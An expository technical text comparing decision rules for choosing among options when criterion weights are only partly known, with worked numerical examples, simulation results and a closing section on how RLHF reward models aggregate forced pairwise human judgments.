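When the compatible set narrows, a set-valued rule can drop options but not add them. Troffaes points out that maximin and maximax lack this property and usually return a single option even under complete ignorance. Minimax regret behaves the same way.

| Compatible set | Maximin | Maximax | Minimax regret | E-admissibility |
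|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | E | F | E (1.75) | A, B, C, F |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | E | B | E (0.53) | A, B, C |
| 0.28 to 0.55 | E | B | E (0.53) | B, C |
| 0.42 to 0.55 | C | C | C (0) | C |

Maximax moves from F to B to C as the set narrows. Maximin stays with E for the first three sets and then switches to C, so its choice does not show how much the decision maker still has to learn. The minimax regret value in brackets does show this. It cannot rise as the set narrows, although the option that attains it may change.

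Maximin has a further problem when the unknowns are weights, because its choice depends on where each scale's zero is set. Suppose an analyst adds one unit to every option's second score. The differences between options stay the same, but C now has a value of 3.00 at every weight, while E's lowest value is 2.65, so maximin switches from E to C. Minimax regret still picks E because it uses only those differences.

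Minimax regret, by contrast, depends on which options are available. Without B, the best value at w = 0.28 is only 2.35, so C's largest regret drops to 0.10. E's is 0.45, so the rule picks C. Adding B, which the rule does not choose, changes the choice from C to E. This violates the Chernoff condition, which all three set-valued rules satisfy. Salo and Hämäläinen give a similar example and conclude that anyone who finds such reversals unacceptable should not use minimax regret to choose. They still consider it useful for deciding when to stop asking questions.

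### Returning at most k options

Sometimes the decision maker does not need a single option, only a list short enough to examine. Maximality may return anything from one option to the whole menu. Nakharutai and colleagues therefore let her set a limit k in advance and choose the k options by regret. Their rule has two versions, both described as a contest with an opponent:

- In the minimax version, she first commits to one option on the list. The opponent then picks the option outside the list that can beat it by the most.
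- In the maximin version, the opponent first picks an option outside the list. She then answers with the option on the list that limits her loss the most.

Each version looks for the list with the smallest resulting loss. If that loss is negative, or if the menu has no more than k options, the rule returns the maximal options instead. With k = 1, both versions are the same as ordinary minimax regret. For the six options they give:

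| k | Minimax version | Maximin version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E (0.53) | E (0.53) |
| 2 | B, C (0.10) | B, C (0.10) |
| 3 | A, B, C (0.08) | A, B, C (0.07) |
| 4 | A, B, C, F (0.07) | A, B, C, E (−0.02) |

E is the best single choice but is not on the best list of two, so adding one option at a time does not always find the best list. At k = 4, the minimax version includes F and leaves out E, whereas maximality keeps E and rules out F. The minimax version compares every outside option with the same member of the list, here C. F can beat C by 0.08 but E can beat C by only 0.07, so F gets the last place on the list. The maximin version can compare F with A, which is always better than F, so it can leave out F and include E.

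Nakharutai and colleagues prove that every best list under the minimax version includes at least one maximal option, and that at least one best list under the maximin version does. The minimax version is fast to compute because it requires only the largest difference for each pair of options and some sorting. For the maximin version, even checking whether some list of k options keeps the loss below a given level is NP-complete, although the amount of computation stays limited when k is small.

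They also tested both versions on 500 random problems, each with 20 options, exactly six of which were maximal. The table shows how often the list contained only maximal options.

| k | Minimax version | Maximin version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 44.0% | 100% |

The last result for the maximin version follows from the definition. When k is six and there are six maximal options, the list of all six has a negative loss, because each non-maximal option loses to some maximal option. The results for smaller k do provide evidence, though only from random problems. Nakharutai and colleagues recommend the maximin version whenever it is feasible.

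The two versions can also produce different kinds of list. In one of the paper's examples, a program has to decide which of three labels apply to an item, and all eight combinations are maximal. With k = 2, the minimax version returns two opposite answers, the first label alone and the other two together. The maximin version returns two answers that differ only in the third label, the most uncertain one. Someone who wants contrasting possibilities might prefer the minimax list, even though its loss is higher by the maximin measure (0.6 against 0.4).

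### Choosing the next question

Suppose an analyst asks the decision maker whether she prefers (2.2, 2.2) to A, which scores (4, 0). The first option is worth 2.2 at every weight and A is worth 4w, so if she says yes, w is below 0.55. Interval dominance and maximality then each leave B, C and E, and E-admissibility leaves B and C. The largest regret of E is still 0.53, because it occurs against B at w = 0.28, the lower end of the range, which her answer did not change.

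A better question is whether she prefers the current minimax-regret choice or the option that causes its largest regret. Here the two options are E and B, which are equally good at w = 0.4125.

| Question | Her answer | Range for w | Maximal options | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 2.2) or A? | (2.2, 2.2) | 0.28 to 0.55 | B, C, E | E (0.53) |
| (2.2, 2.2) or A? | A | 0.55 to 0.70 | A, C | C (0.10) |
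| E or B? | B | 0.28 to 0.4125 | B, C | B (0.06) |
| E or B? | E | 0.4125 to 0.70 | A, C | C (0.10) |

(The third row treats her preference for B over E as strict, which excludes the tie at 0.4125.)

The second question guarantees a regret of at most 0.10 whatever she answers, while the first guarantees only 0.53. No other comparison can guarantee less than 0.10, because with two criteria an answer cuts the interval at one point, and every cut leaves a regret of at least 0.10 on one side.

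The analyst can also compare averages if she assumes probabilities for the answers. If all weights from 0.28 to 0.70 are equally likely, the remaining regret averages 0.38 after the first question and 0.09 after the second. The number of maximal options falls from four to an average of 2.6 after the first question and to two after the second.

Both measures favour the second question here, but they can conflict. A question can score well on the option count by removing options that were never serious candidates, and a few near-copies of the same option can dominate the count. Under E-admissibility, the count does not distinguish the two questions, because each leaves two options whatever the answer. Regret seems better when the aim is a good final choice, and the count seems better when someone has to inspect every remaining option.

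Salo and Hämäläinen also warn that decision rules can treat options unfairly. Suppose one option is good only on the first criterion and another only on the second, and the analyst has just an upper bound on how much each criterion matters. Maximax tends to favour the option whose criterion has the looser bound, because the analyst knows less about how much that criterion matters. Salo and Hämäläinen advise asking about all criteria equally thoroughly and scoring every option before applying a rule. When there are many options, they suggest starting with wide ranges that almost certainly contain the true values, because these may eliminate many options with little effort.

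### How much a few rounds of answers achieve

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) tests a method that spreads the questions over several short sessions. In each session, a person sorts a few options into levels and puts blank cards between neighbouring levels, with more cards for a bigger difference. The method treats the answers as noisy evidence about the person's value function and starts each session from the probabilities that the previous one produced.

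The test used simulated people, with 10 to 50 options, three to nine criteria, and three to five options per session. Without ties, each session therefore gave two to four comparisons of neighbouring options, and ten sessions gave 20 to 40. After one session, the better of two algorithms ranked the truly best option first in 40% of runs, compared with 25% for an older deck-of-cards method. The better algorithm put 14.5% of options in exactly the right place after one session, 19.0% after three and 28.8% after ten.

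In Grillo and Zappalà's results, the second and third sessions provided about a third of the improvement in exact ranks between the first session and the tenth, and 42% of the improvement in comparisons between pairs of options. The next seven sessions provided the rest, which was more than half on both measures. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a long interaction is unnecessary because most of the benefit arrives early.

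These are measures of accuracy after a fixed number of sessions, and they do not show how many questions a person needs before she can decide. The method has no rule for choosing which options to show, and the simulation drew them at random. Questions chosen to reduce regret might need fewer answers, but the study did not test this. (It does prove bounds on "regret", but there the word means extra error in predicting the person's next answers, not value lost by choosing the wrong option.)

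The method worked well despite mistakes. Even when about half of the card counts were wrong, the better algorithm ordered 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 87% when the answers were perfect. Reversed comparisons rose from 18.7% in sessions with three options to 24.5% in sessions with five, because options in a larger group tend to be closer in value. People who answer unreliably may therefore do better with more sessions of fewer options.

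### When to stop asking

The clearest reason to stop asking questions is that only one option survives. If the decision maker prefers (2.2, 2.2) to A and then E to B, her weight is between 0.4125 and 0.55, and all three set-valued rules leave only C. Further answers can't change this result as long as the weighted sum correctly represents her preferences and she doesn't revise her earlier answers.

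She can often stop earlier, once the largest regret is too small to matter to her. The analyst should express this regret in terms she can judge. At w = 0.28, for example, a regret of 0.53 is equivalent to about 0.74 units on the second criterion. The accuracy of the scores also limits how far it is useful to reduce the regret. If errors in the scores could shift the difference between two options by 0.10, there is little point in asking more about the weights to remove a regret of 0.06, and checking the scores would help more.

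Salo and Hämäläinen propose asking further questions only while the expected gain in value from the next one is at least as great as the burden of asking it. Their example has an option for every pair of non-negative scores whose squares add up to one. Suppose the person says only that the first criterion matters more, and its weight is in fact twice the second. Maximax picks (1, 0), which is worth 0.079 less than the best option. If she adds that the first weight is at most three times the second, the loss falls to about 0.008. Her bound is 50% too high, yet it removes nine tenths of the loss, so asking for an exact ratio may not be worth the effort. They treat the rule as a conceptual framework, since specifying the probabilities it needs would take more effort than the questions it might save.

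When to stop also depends on what the decision is for. Grillo and Zappalà illustrate their method by ranking the health care of 21 Italian regions with an imagined decision maker. With a weighted sum, the share of sampled weights under which Veneto ranked first rose from 68% after one session to 79% after two and 89% after three. The share under which Emilia-Romagna ranked above Trento was 48%, then 52%, then 57%. Someone who needed only the top region might have stopped by the third session, but finding the order of the next few would have required more sessions. These percentages, unlike a set-valued result, depend on the assumed starting probabilities.

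Several signs suggest that the analyst should check earlier answers or the model before choosing anything. The most obvious is an answer that empties the compatible set. If the decision maker has already implied that w is below 0.55 and then says she prefers A to C, which requires w above 2/3, no value of w is left and none of the rules can be applied. Grillo and Zappalà's method still produces a ranking in such cases, even if the decision maker's preferences do not fit the model.

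If the regret stays the same after several answers, the questions may be about the wrong part of the range. If the decision maker objects to the recommended option, asking her to compare it directly with its closest rival may reveal an earlier mistake or a wrong model.

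## How the surviving set compares with a full weighted score

An analyst can avoid sets by picking one plausible weight and ranking the options by their weighted sums. This gives a single answer unless options tie for first, and it requires no further questions. In the six-option example, the midpoint of the range from 0.28 to 0.70 is w = 0.49. At that weight, C scores 2.49, E 2.35 and B 2.04, so the analyst recommends C. That choice is sensible because C is E-admissible and is best at nearly two thirds of the compatible weights.

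The ranking at w = 0.49 does not show that B is best when w is below 0.4 and A is best when w is above 2/3. How much this matters depends on how often a single weight leads to the wrong option and how much value the decision maker then loses.

### Equal, midpoint and rank-based weights

The simplest method gives every criterion the same weight, but this is not neutral because the result depends on the units. If only C, D and E are available, C scores highest, at 2.50, with equal weights per unit (w = 0.5). If the analyst first rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 over these three options, equal weights correspond to w = 0.286, and E scores highest, at 2.35, against 2.29 for both C and D.

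A midpoint weight is the middle of a weight's interval. With three or more criteria, the midpoints may not add up to one. In the five-option example from Kikuti and colleagues, the three midpoints (0.225, 0.30 and 0.50) add up to 1.025. After they are rescaled to add up to one, a₂ scores highest with 5.37, ahead of a₃ with 5.00 and a₁ with 4.51.

Rank-order-centroid (ROC) weights need only a ranking of the criteria by importance. If criterion 1 is the most important of n criteria and criterion n the least, the weight of criterion i is

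wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

For three criteria, this gives weights of 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, which are the average of the three corners of the set of weights that fit the ranking: (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first weight, for example, is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611.

The ROC formula uses only the ranking, so its weights can contradict the decision maker's other statements. Suppose she says that a unit on the first criterion counts at least as much as a unit on the second. The ROC weight is then w = 0.75, where A and F tie for first place with 3.00. But she has already implied that w is at most 0.70, and at every such weight F is worse than A. An analyst who used both statements would average over the range from 0.50 to 0.70 and get w = 0.60, where C wins with 2.60.

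### Why averaging leads back to one weight

An analyst who is unsure of the weight might prefer to average each option's value over all the compatible weights. For a weighted sum, this gives the same result as scoring once at the average weight. If E[w] is the average of w under some probability distribution, then

E[V(w)] = E[w]·s₁ + (1 − E[w])·s₂ = V(E[w]).

The best theoretical argument for complete aggregation is that someone who accepts a probability distribution over the weights, and wants the highest value on average, needs only the mean weight to choose. If all weights from 0.28 to 0.70 are equally likely, C averages 2.49. Someone who always knew the exact weight and chose accordingly would average 2.58, so learning the weight adds only 0.09 on average.

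The same calculation doesn't show how uncertain the choice is. Suppose the weight is either 0.28 or 0.70, with equal probability. The mean is still 0.49 and C still averages 2.49, but C is now not the best option at either weight. It scores 0.60 below the best option in one case and 0.10 below in the other, or 0.35 below on average. C is still the best single choice for someone who must decide now, but asking one question about the weight would be worth nearly four times as much as before.

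### The share of weights at which each option wins

An intermediate approach reports each option's winning share, which is the fraction of the compatible set where that option is best. In the six-option example, C's share is 63%. In the five-option example, a₂'s share is 70%, a₁'s is 22% and a₃'s is 8%. With many criteria, analysts estimate these shares by drawing weights at random and counting how often each option wins.

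Winning shares keep more information than a single score and, unlike E-admissibility, distinguish strong candidates from marginal ones. However, they depend on which quantity the analyst assumes is uniformly distributed. If w lies between 0.28 and 0.70, a unit on the first criterion counts between 0.39 and 2.33 times as much as a unit on the second. Spreading the probability evenly over this ratio, or over its inverse, is as natural as spreading it over w.

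| Quantity assumed uniform | B wins | C wins | A wins | Mean of w | Best at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weight w | 29% | 63% | 8% | 0.49 | C |
| First weight divided by second | 14% | 69% | 17% | 0.55 | C |
| Second weight divided by first | 50% | 47% | 3% | 0.43 | C |

Under the last assumption, B has the largest share. The score at the mean weight picks C in all three cases, so in this example it is less sensitive to the assumption than the shares are. The surviving sets do not change, because they do not use probabilities.

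An option's share of the weights also depends on which other options are included. Salo and Hämäläinen give an example with two options that score (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.6). With no information about the weights, the first option scores highest for 7/13 of the possible weights and the second for 6/13. Adding a third option with scores (0.6, 0.225) changes the shares to 4/13, 5/13 and 4/13, so the second option overtakes the first although neither option's scores have changed. If all weights are equally likely, the mean weight is 0.5. At that weight, the third option has the highest score, 0.4125, and the first still ranks above the second, 0.35 to 0.30.

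A tolerance makes the shares more informative. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) counts how often an option comes within a chosen distance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.25 and w uniformly distributed, C qualifies at 83% of the weights in the six-option example, E at 60%, B at 40%, A at 28%, F at 23% and D at none. E never wins, but it comes within the tolerance more often than A or B.

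### How often one score finds the best option

Researchers usually test these shortcuts by simulation. They generate problems with known "true" weights, give a rule only part of the information, and check whether it picks the option that is best under the true weights. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* credits Barron and Barrett with introducing this procedure to a field that had relied mostly on case studies. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared three formulas for turning a ranking into weights. All three worked surprisingly well, and ROC weights were the most accurate.

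In *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, Sarabando and Dias (2009) summarise their earlier comparison of ROC weights with maximin, minimax regret and central values (the midpoint of each option's value range). The rules used exact scores but only a ranking of the weights. ROC weights did best, finding the true best option in 79% to 88% of problems. Keeping the top two options by ROC score retained the true best in 90% of cases, and keeping three retained it in 95%.

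In their 2009 study, Sarabando and Dias also replaced the exact scores with rankings. They generated 5,000 random problems for each combination of 5, 10 or 15 criteria and 5, 10 or 15 options. They drew every score independently from a uniform distribution, then rescaled each criterion so that its best option scored 1 and its worst 0. They drew the true weights uniformly from all the weights that fit the ranking. In some versions, they also gave the rules the order of the gaps between neighbouring options on each criterion, such as whether the step from third to second place was larger than the step from second to first.

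| Information given to the rule | True best option found | Average loss when missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, ranked scores and gaps | 91–93% | 0.007–0.032 |
| Exact weights, ranked scores | 77–81% | 0.024–0.066 |
| Ranked weights, ranked scores and gaps | 79–84% | 0.022–0.066 |
| Ranked weights, ranked scores | 71–76% | 0.035–0.082 |

Overall value runs from 0 to 1, so these losses are small. Sarabando and Dias do not say whether the averages cover all problems or only the misses, but their figures imply that they cover only the misses. In the smallest problems, the rule with exact weights and ranked gaps missed 9% of the time, with an average loss of 0.032. If that average covered all problems, the average loss per miss would be about 0.35, but the largest loss they report for that case is 0.25. Averaged over every problem of that size, the rule with ranked weights and gaps lost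 about 0.011. The largest losses were much larger than the averages. With ranked weights, they reached 0.49 when the gaps were known and 0.54 when they were not.

A set-valued rule may return several options, so it cannot be compared directly with rules that return only one. If the person's statements are true and the scores are exact, the surviving set always contains the best option. Keeping the top two options by rank-order centroid (ROC) score often gives a shorter list, but that list may leave out the best option.

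#### What the simulations assume

The design of these tests favours ROC weights. The true weights were drawn uniformly from the set that fits the ranking, and the ROC weights are the mean of that distribution. The averaging result implies that, when the scores are known, no other rule using the same information can lose less value on average. The simulations therefore show how large the loss is under this assumption, but they provide little evidence about whether ROC weights resemble real people's weights.

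*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights elicited from people. The sum reciprocal formula came closest to the elicited weights on average. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did equally well on three of the four measures, and the rank-sum formula was generally next. For three criteria, the fixed ratio gives weights of 0.449, 0.321 and 0.230. ROC weights are much steeper, giving 0.611 to the first criterion and 0.111 to the last. Weights closer to the elicited ones do not guarantee better choices, but this difference in steepness is a reason to distrust the exact hit rates.

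Salo and Hämäläinen's simulations, in which central values lost the least, had a similar bias, because each interval extended by the same factor above and below the true ratio between two weights. If the true ratio is 2 and the factor is 1.5, the interval runs from 1.33 to 3, and anyone who knows the method can recover the true ratio by taking the square root of 1.33 × 3. Real intervals need not be centred on the truth in this way. Salo and Hämäläinen add that the result depends on assumptions such as uncorrelated options.

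Another limitation is that the scores are random and independent, while real shortlists often involve trade-offs. In the six-option example, one criterion ranks the options in the reverse order of the other, which would happen in only about one in 720 problems with independent scores.

People also make mistakes when they state weights. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated unbiased judgements with random error, and compared equal weights, two rank-based methods and direct ratio judgements. The ratio judgements did better than the rankings at some levels of error, so asking people for rankings, though easier, does not always lead to better decisions.

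#### Nine sites for a nuclear plant

Sarabando and Dias also apply their rules to a real study that compared nine sites for a nuclear plant on six criteria. With the original weights, site 3 was best at 0.913, just ahead of site 2 at 0.907. With the exact scores but only a ranking of the weights, ROC weights also picked site 3. With only rankings of both scores and weights, site 2 came first, whether or not the order of the gaps between scores was included, so the chosen site's original overall score was only 0.006 below the best.

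With the same exact scores, the same ranking of weights narrows the choice to seven sites under interval dominance and to sites 2, 3 and 9 under both maximality and E-admissibility. The table gives these three sites' values, scaled so that the best site on each criterion scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Weights | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the most important criterion | **1.000** | 0.920 | 0.375 |
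| Divided equally between the top two | 0.646 | **0.789** | 0.602 |
| Divided equally among all six | 0.650 | 0.611 | **0.705** |
| ROC weights | 0.766 | **0.769** | 0.636 |

The ROC score ranks the right site first, but only by 0.003, which is too small a margin to rely on. The surviving set shows which sites are still in contention and what would separate them. If the decision maker adds that the most important criterion should get at least 30% of the weight, site 3 is better than site 9 under all compatible weights, and only sites 2 and 3 remain.

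### Ranking classifiers on several measures

Researchers who develop classifiers, programs that assign cases to classes, face a similar choice between one score and a partial ranking. They usually test several methods on many data sets and measure performance in several ways. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) compares eight methods on 16 data sets by accuracy, area under the curve (AUC, how well a method ranks positive cases above negative ones) and Brier score (the error of predicted probabilities).

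Their method builds on the preference systems introduced earlier, in which one relation ranks outcomes and another ranks differences between outcomes. Here an outcome is a vector of three results on one data set. A compatible value function must meet two requirements:

- A vector that is better on every measure has a higher value.
- If one improvement is at least as large as another on every measure, it adds at least as much value.

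One classifier dominates another if its average value over the data sets is at least as high under every compatible value function. This is the pairwise test used in maximality, applied to value functions instead of weights. The analyst checks each pair with a linear program that minimises the difference in average value.

The program imposes the second requirement only on the vectors of results that occur in the benchmark, at most 128 here, and on two extreme vectors. Value functions that are not weighted sums can therefore satisfy it, which makes dominance harder to establish. If the requirement held for every conceivable vector, equal improvements would be worth the same wherever they started, and only weighted sums would satisfy it.

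#### The partial ranking and the averages

Jansen and colleagues do not calculate a weighted score, but their AUC results allow a simple average over the 16 data sets.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.886 |
| Random forest | 0.880 |
| Boosted stumps (very small trees) | 0.879 |
| Ridge regression | 0.870 |
| Elastic net | 0.869 |
| Lasso | 0.869 |
| Unpenalised regression | 0.863 |
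| Single decision tree | 0.813 |

Generalised stochastic dominance also ranks gradient-boosted trees first and the next two methods directly below them. But it does not rank those two against each other, while their averages differ by less than 0.001. It also leaves the four regression methods unranked among themselves. It mostly leaves methods unranked where their averages are close.

A Pareto test is much weaker. If each data set counts as a separate criterion, the AUC results rule out only the single decision tree, which boosted stumps and gradient-boosted trees both beat on all 16 data sets. Adding accuracy and Brier score as criteria cannot rule out any of the other seven methods. Jansen and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the size of the differences, which gives ordinary first-order stochastic dominance. They could then rank only two pairs, with boosted stumps and gradient-boosted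 trees each above the single tree.

Raising a threshold δ, the smallest difference in value that a strict preference must produce, can make the ranking more complete. At δ = 0.004, ridge regression dominates elastic net and lasso. At 0.0077, the largest threshold possible with these data, unpenalised regression dominates all three penalised versions, even though its average AUC is lower, mainly because it does much worse on two data sets. A high threshold excludes value functions that give almost no value to tiny differences, so it seems to favour methods that win often by small margins. The extra rankings therefore depend on an assumption that may not suit a reader who cares about occasional large failures.

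Random forest and boosted stumps stay unranked at every threshold, as do elastic net and lasso.

#### Allowing for the choice of data sets

Sixteen other data sets might give a different order, so Jansen and colleagues test each dominance by randomly swapping the two classifiers' results and solving the linear program again. With δ = 0, no ranking remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With δ = 0.00001, they report that every other method significantly dominates the single tree, and that gradient-boosted trees dominate all but two of the others.

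How many of these results remain significant depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among all 56 ordered pairs requires a method to beat more than 99.9% of the random exchanges. In the published figures, only four results clearly reach that level, all against the single tree. In a separate simulation with seven artificial classifiers, the dominance order before testing recovered the true order about as well as average ranks did, and the advantage appeared only in the significance tests.

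Adding an option can reverse the order of two others under average ranks, but it can't change whether one dominates the other, because dominance depends only on their own results. Jansen and colleagues give an example in which one classifier scores 0.8 on three data sets and 0.6 on two, while another scores 0.6 on the first three and 0.8 on the other two. With 2 points for first place on each data set and 1 for second, the first classifier leads by 8 to 7. Suppose a third classifier scores 0.9 on the first three data sets and 0.7 on the other two. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, the first classifier still has 8 points, but the second now has 9. An average of the scores themselves also depends only on each classifier's own results, so the example is an objection to ranks, not to complete aggregation in general.

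The partial ranking also takes far more computation than an average. The number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of distinct result vectors. For 128 vectors, that is up to about 268 million constraints, although many pairs of vectors cannot be compared and so add none.

### The objection that set-valued rules permit too much

Critics usually complain that set-valued rules permit almost any option when little is known. Suppose A and B are the only options. Raising both of A's scores by 1.75 would more than double A's value at w = 0.28, but B would still be worth 0.01 more than A there, so maximality would still permit B.

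The dispute is sharpest for sets of probabilities. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces maximality to Amartya Sen's work in 1970. It also points to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who applied the rule to charitable giving in his 2020 paper *Maximal Cluelessness*. Mogensen argued that the indirect effects of a donation are very important and very hard to predict. If a donor's set of probabilities reflects this, maximality may not rank a charity with large proven benefits above one with small proven benefits.

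For example, suppose one charity does 100 units of foreseeable good and another does 1. The difference between their unforeseeable effects could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The total difference then lies between −901 and 1,099, so maximality permits choosing either. Many people find this unacceptable, since the evidence clearly favours the first charity.

Defenders reply that the width of the range reflects the donor's uncertainty, which the rule should not hide. Averaging over the range gives the first charity a lead of 99 units, but only because the range is centred on zero. If it ran from −1,100 to 900 instead, the second charity would lead by 1 unit. A donor who cannot say which range is right has no good reason to trust either average.

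Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an option to survive. In *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022) distinguish a strong reading of a choice set, on which its members are optimal, from a weak reading, on which the available information cannot reject them. They allow only the weak reading for undominated options. On this reading, the less effective charity survives because the stated beliefs do not rule it out. The rule does not recommend it, and the donor may still use another principle to choose.

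The reply is convincing only if the range describes what the person thinks. A range can be wide because nobody asked another question, or because the analyst included extreme values to be safe. In the siting example, site 9 survives only because the ranking allows all six criteria to count almost equally, and one modest additional statement removes it. A large surviving set is a reason to ask more questions if that is possible. Maximality gives little guidance where it isn't, as with the remote effects of a donation, and a person who wants more guidance has to openly accept a further assumption.

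### When the weights belong to different people

The same mathematics applies when several people have to choose together. Suppose person i gives option x the value gᵢ(x), and the group's value is

V(x) = d₁g₁(x) + d₂g₂(x) + … + dₖgₖ(x),

where the d's are non-negative, add up to one and measure each person's influence. If nobody has agreed on the influences, every such combination is possible, including those that give all the influence to one person. Maximality then rejects an option exactly when everyone prefers the same rival. If one member in a hundred disagrees, the option survives.

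Suppose three council members have weights of 0.28, 0.49 and 0.70 on the first criterion. Because each uses a weighted sum of the same scores, any division of influence gives the group a weight between 0.28 and 0.70. Each weight in that range represents a possible compromise, though the members themselves hold only three of them. All the earlier results therefore still apply, and maximality keeps A, B, C and E.

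*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* also considers capping each member's influence below half. A member with more than half could exaggerate her preferences and force the group to choose her favourite. In the council, the cap restricts the group's weight to between 0.385 and 0.595. Maximality and E-admissibility then leave only B and C, because C is better than both A and E throughout this range.

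The paper illustrates the method with five doctoral students who evaluated 20 Portuguese cities as venues for a company workshop. They scored each city on five criteria and stated their own weights, but did not decide how much influence each student should have. The simulation drew 5,000 sets of influence values.

| City | Best | Within 0.05 of the best | Within 0.10 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
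| Lisbon | 91.94% | 98.25% | 99.92% |
| Coimbra | 7.94% | 20.06% | 37.95% |
| Porto | 0.12% | 24.73% | 94.40% |

Only Lisbon, Coimbra and Porto were ever best, so unanimity alone reduces the list from 20 cities to three. With the cap on influence, Porto is never best and Lisbon's share rises to 96.40%. If Lisbon is unavailable and a loss of 0.10 is acceptable, Porto is a safer replacement than Coimbra because it is almost always close to the best, even though Coimbra wins more often. The students had similar views, and a more divided group would probably have ruled out fewer cities.

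The same exercise shows that a winning share does not measure how much the group knows. Lisbon's share rose from 91.94% to 95.31% when the simulation used only the ranking of each student's weights, and to 96.28% when it also replaced the exact scores with rankings. Lisbon looked more certain with less information because the simulation filled the gaps with random values. The set of undominated cities grew from three to five, as expected with less information. One of the five, Ponta Delgada, was not best in any of the 5,000 draws.

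Winning shares and caps also require a common scale for different people's values. The students' scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on each criterion, which treats one student's best-to-worst difference as comparable with another's. If an analyst doubled one student's values, that student would count for more in the average, and the shares would change. The set left by unanimity would stay the same, because doubling her values does not alter which cities she prefers.

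## What to ask people, and what a single fitted reward leaves out

Developers of language models also have to choose between a single score and a partial ranking, and they usually choose the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on human judgments. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single number, its reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

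### How picks become a reward

The usual link between picks and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the model assumes that an annotator picks y over z with probability

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The developers find the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable by minimising the sum of −log P over those picks.

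This was still common practice in mid-2026. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey published that June (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), describes pairwise comparisons as the typical form of feedback and the Bradley-Terry model as widely used. It does not estimate how much of a current commercial model's training depends on comparisons. Developers can also use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

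Fitting a reward is complete aggregation, because the fitted reward ranks any two responses, including pairs that no annotator has seen. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that real data sets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair. The reward model has to generalise from these comparisons to new responses, new prompts and people who were never asked. Reward fitting keeps one function, whereas robust ordinal regression would keep every function that fits the annotators' choices.

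### Forced choices between incomparable options

Annotators usually have to pick a response even if they find the two incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what data such picks give a system that learns from them. They assume a rational person with two utilities who settles each forced choice by a weighted sum of the two. For each choice she draws a new weight w from a beta distribution on the range 0 to 1, with mean t and strength s. The larger s is, the less the weight varies.

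Let d₁ and d₂ be x's advantage over y on the two utilities. When s is large, she picks x with a probability of approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is x's advantage at her average weight. The denominator looks like the noise of an unreliable judge, but it varies from pair to pair. If x is better by the same amount on both utilities, the noise is zero. If x is better on one and worse on the other, the two differences add up, so the noise grows as the conflict gets sharper.

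For example, suppose the two utilities are the two scores in the six-option example, t is 0.49, and s is 100. Then τ is about 0.05.

| Choice | First option's advantage at w = 0.49 | Apparent noise | Picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or E | 0.14 | 0.05 | 99.7% |
| C or B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 96.4% |
| E or B | 0.31 | 0.20 | 93.9% |
| A or B | −0.08 | 0.40 | 42.1% |

C's advantage over B is about three times its advantage over E, but she picks C over B less often than she picks C over E. In a Bradley-Terry model, a more frequent pick means a larger gap in reward, so C comes out 5.97 above E and only 3.29 above B. A reward fitted to many answers about only C versus B and C versus E would therefore place B above E and predict that she picks B over E about 94% of the time, when she actually picks E about 94% of the time. If the data covered all three pairs equally, the fit would give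 the right order of C, E, B. The error comes from combining sparse comparisons with the assumption that every pair is equally noisy.

Training can then amplify the error. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. At β = 1, the mistaken reward gap between B and E multiplies B's probability relative to E's by about 14.

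This describes real annotators well only if their weights vary from one choice to the next. Someone who always used w = 0.49 would answer consistently, so her picks would not reveal a conflict. Benavoli and colleagues cite research in which people choose partly at random among undominated options, but they do not test their formula on annotators. Their derivation supports the claim that forced picks mix conflict with error and that a model with constant noise cannot separate the two. That claim is narrower than their conclusion that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start".

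Forced choices also cause errors in set-valued rules. Suppose the decision maker's weight could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.70, and she has to choose between A and B. If she says A, the analyst records w > 0.5. All three rules then reject B, although she never meant to rule it out. If she says B the next time, no weight is consistent with both answers.

### How much each prompt matters

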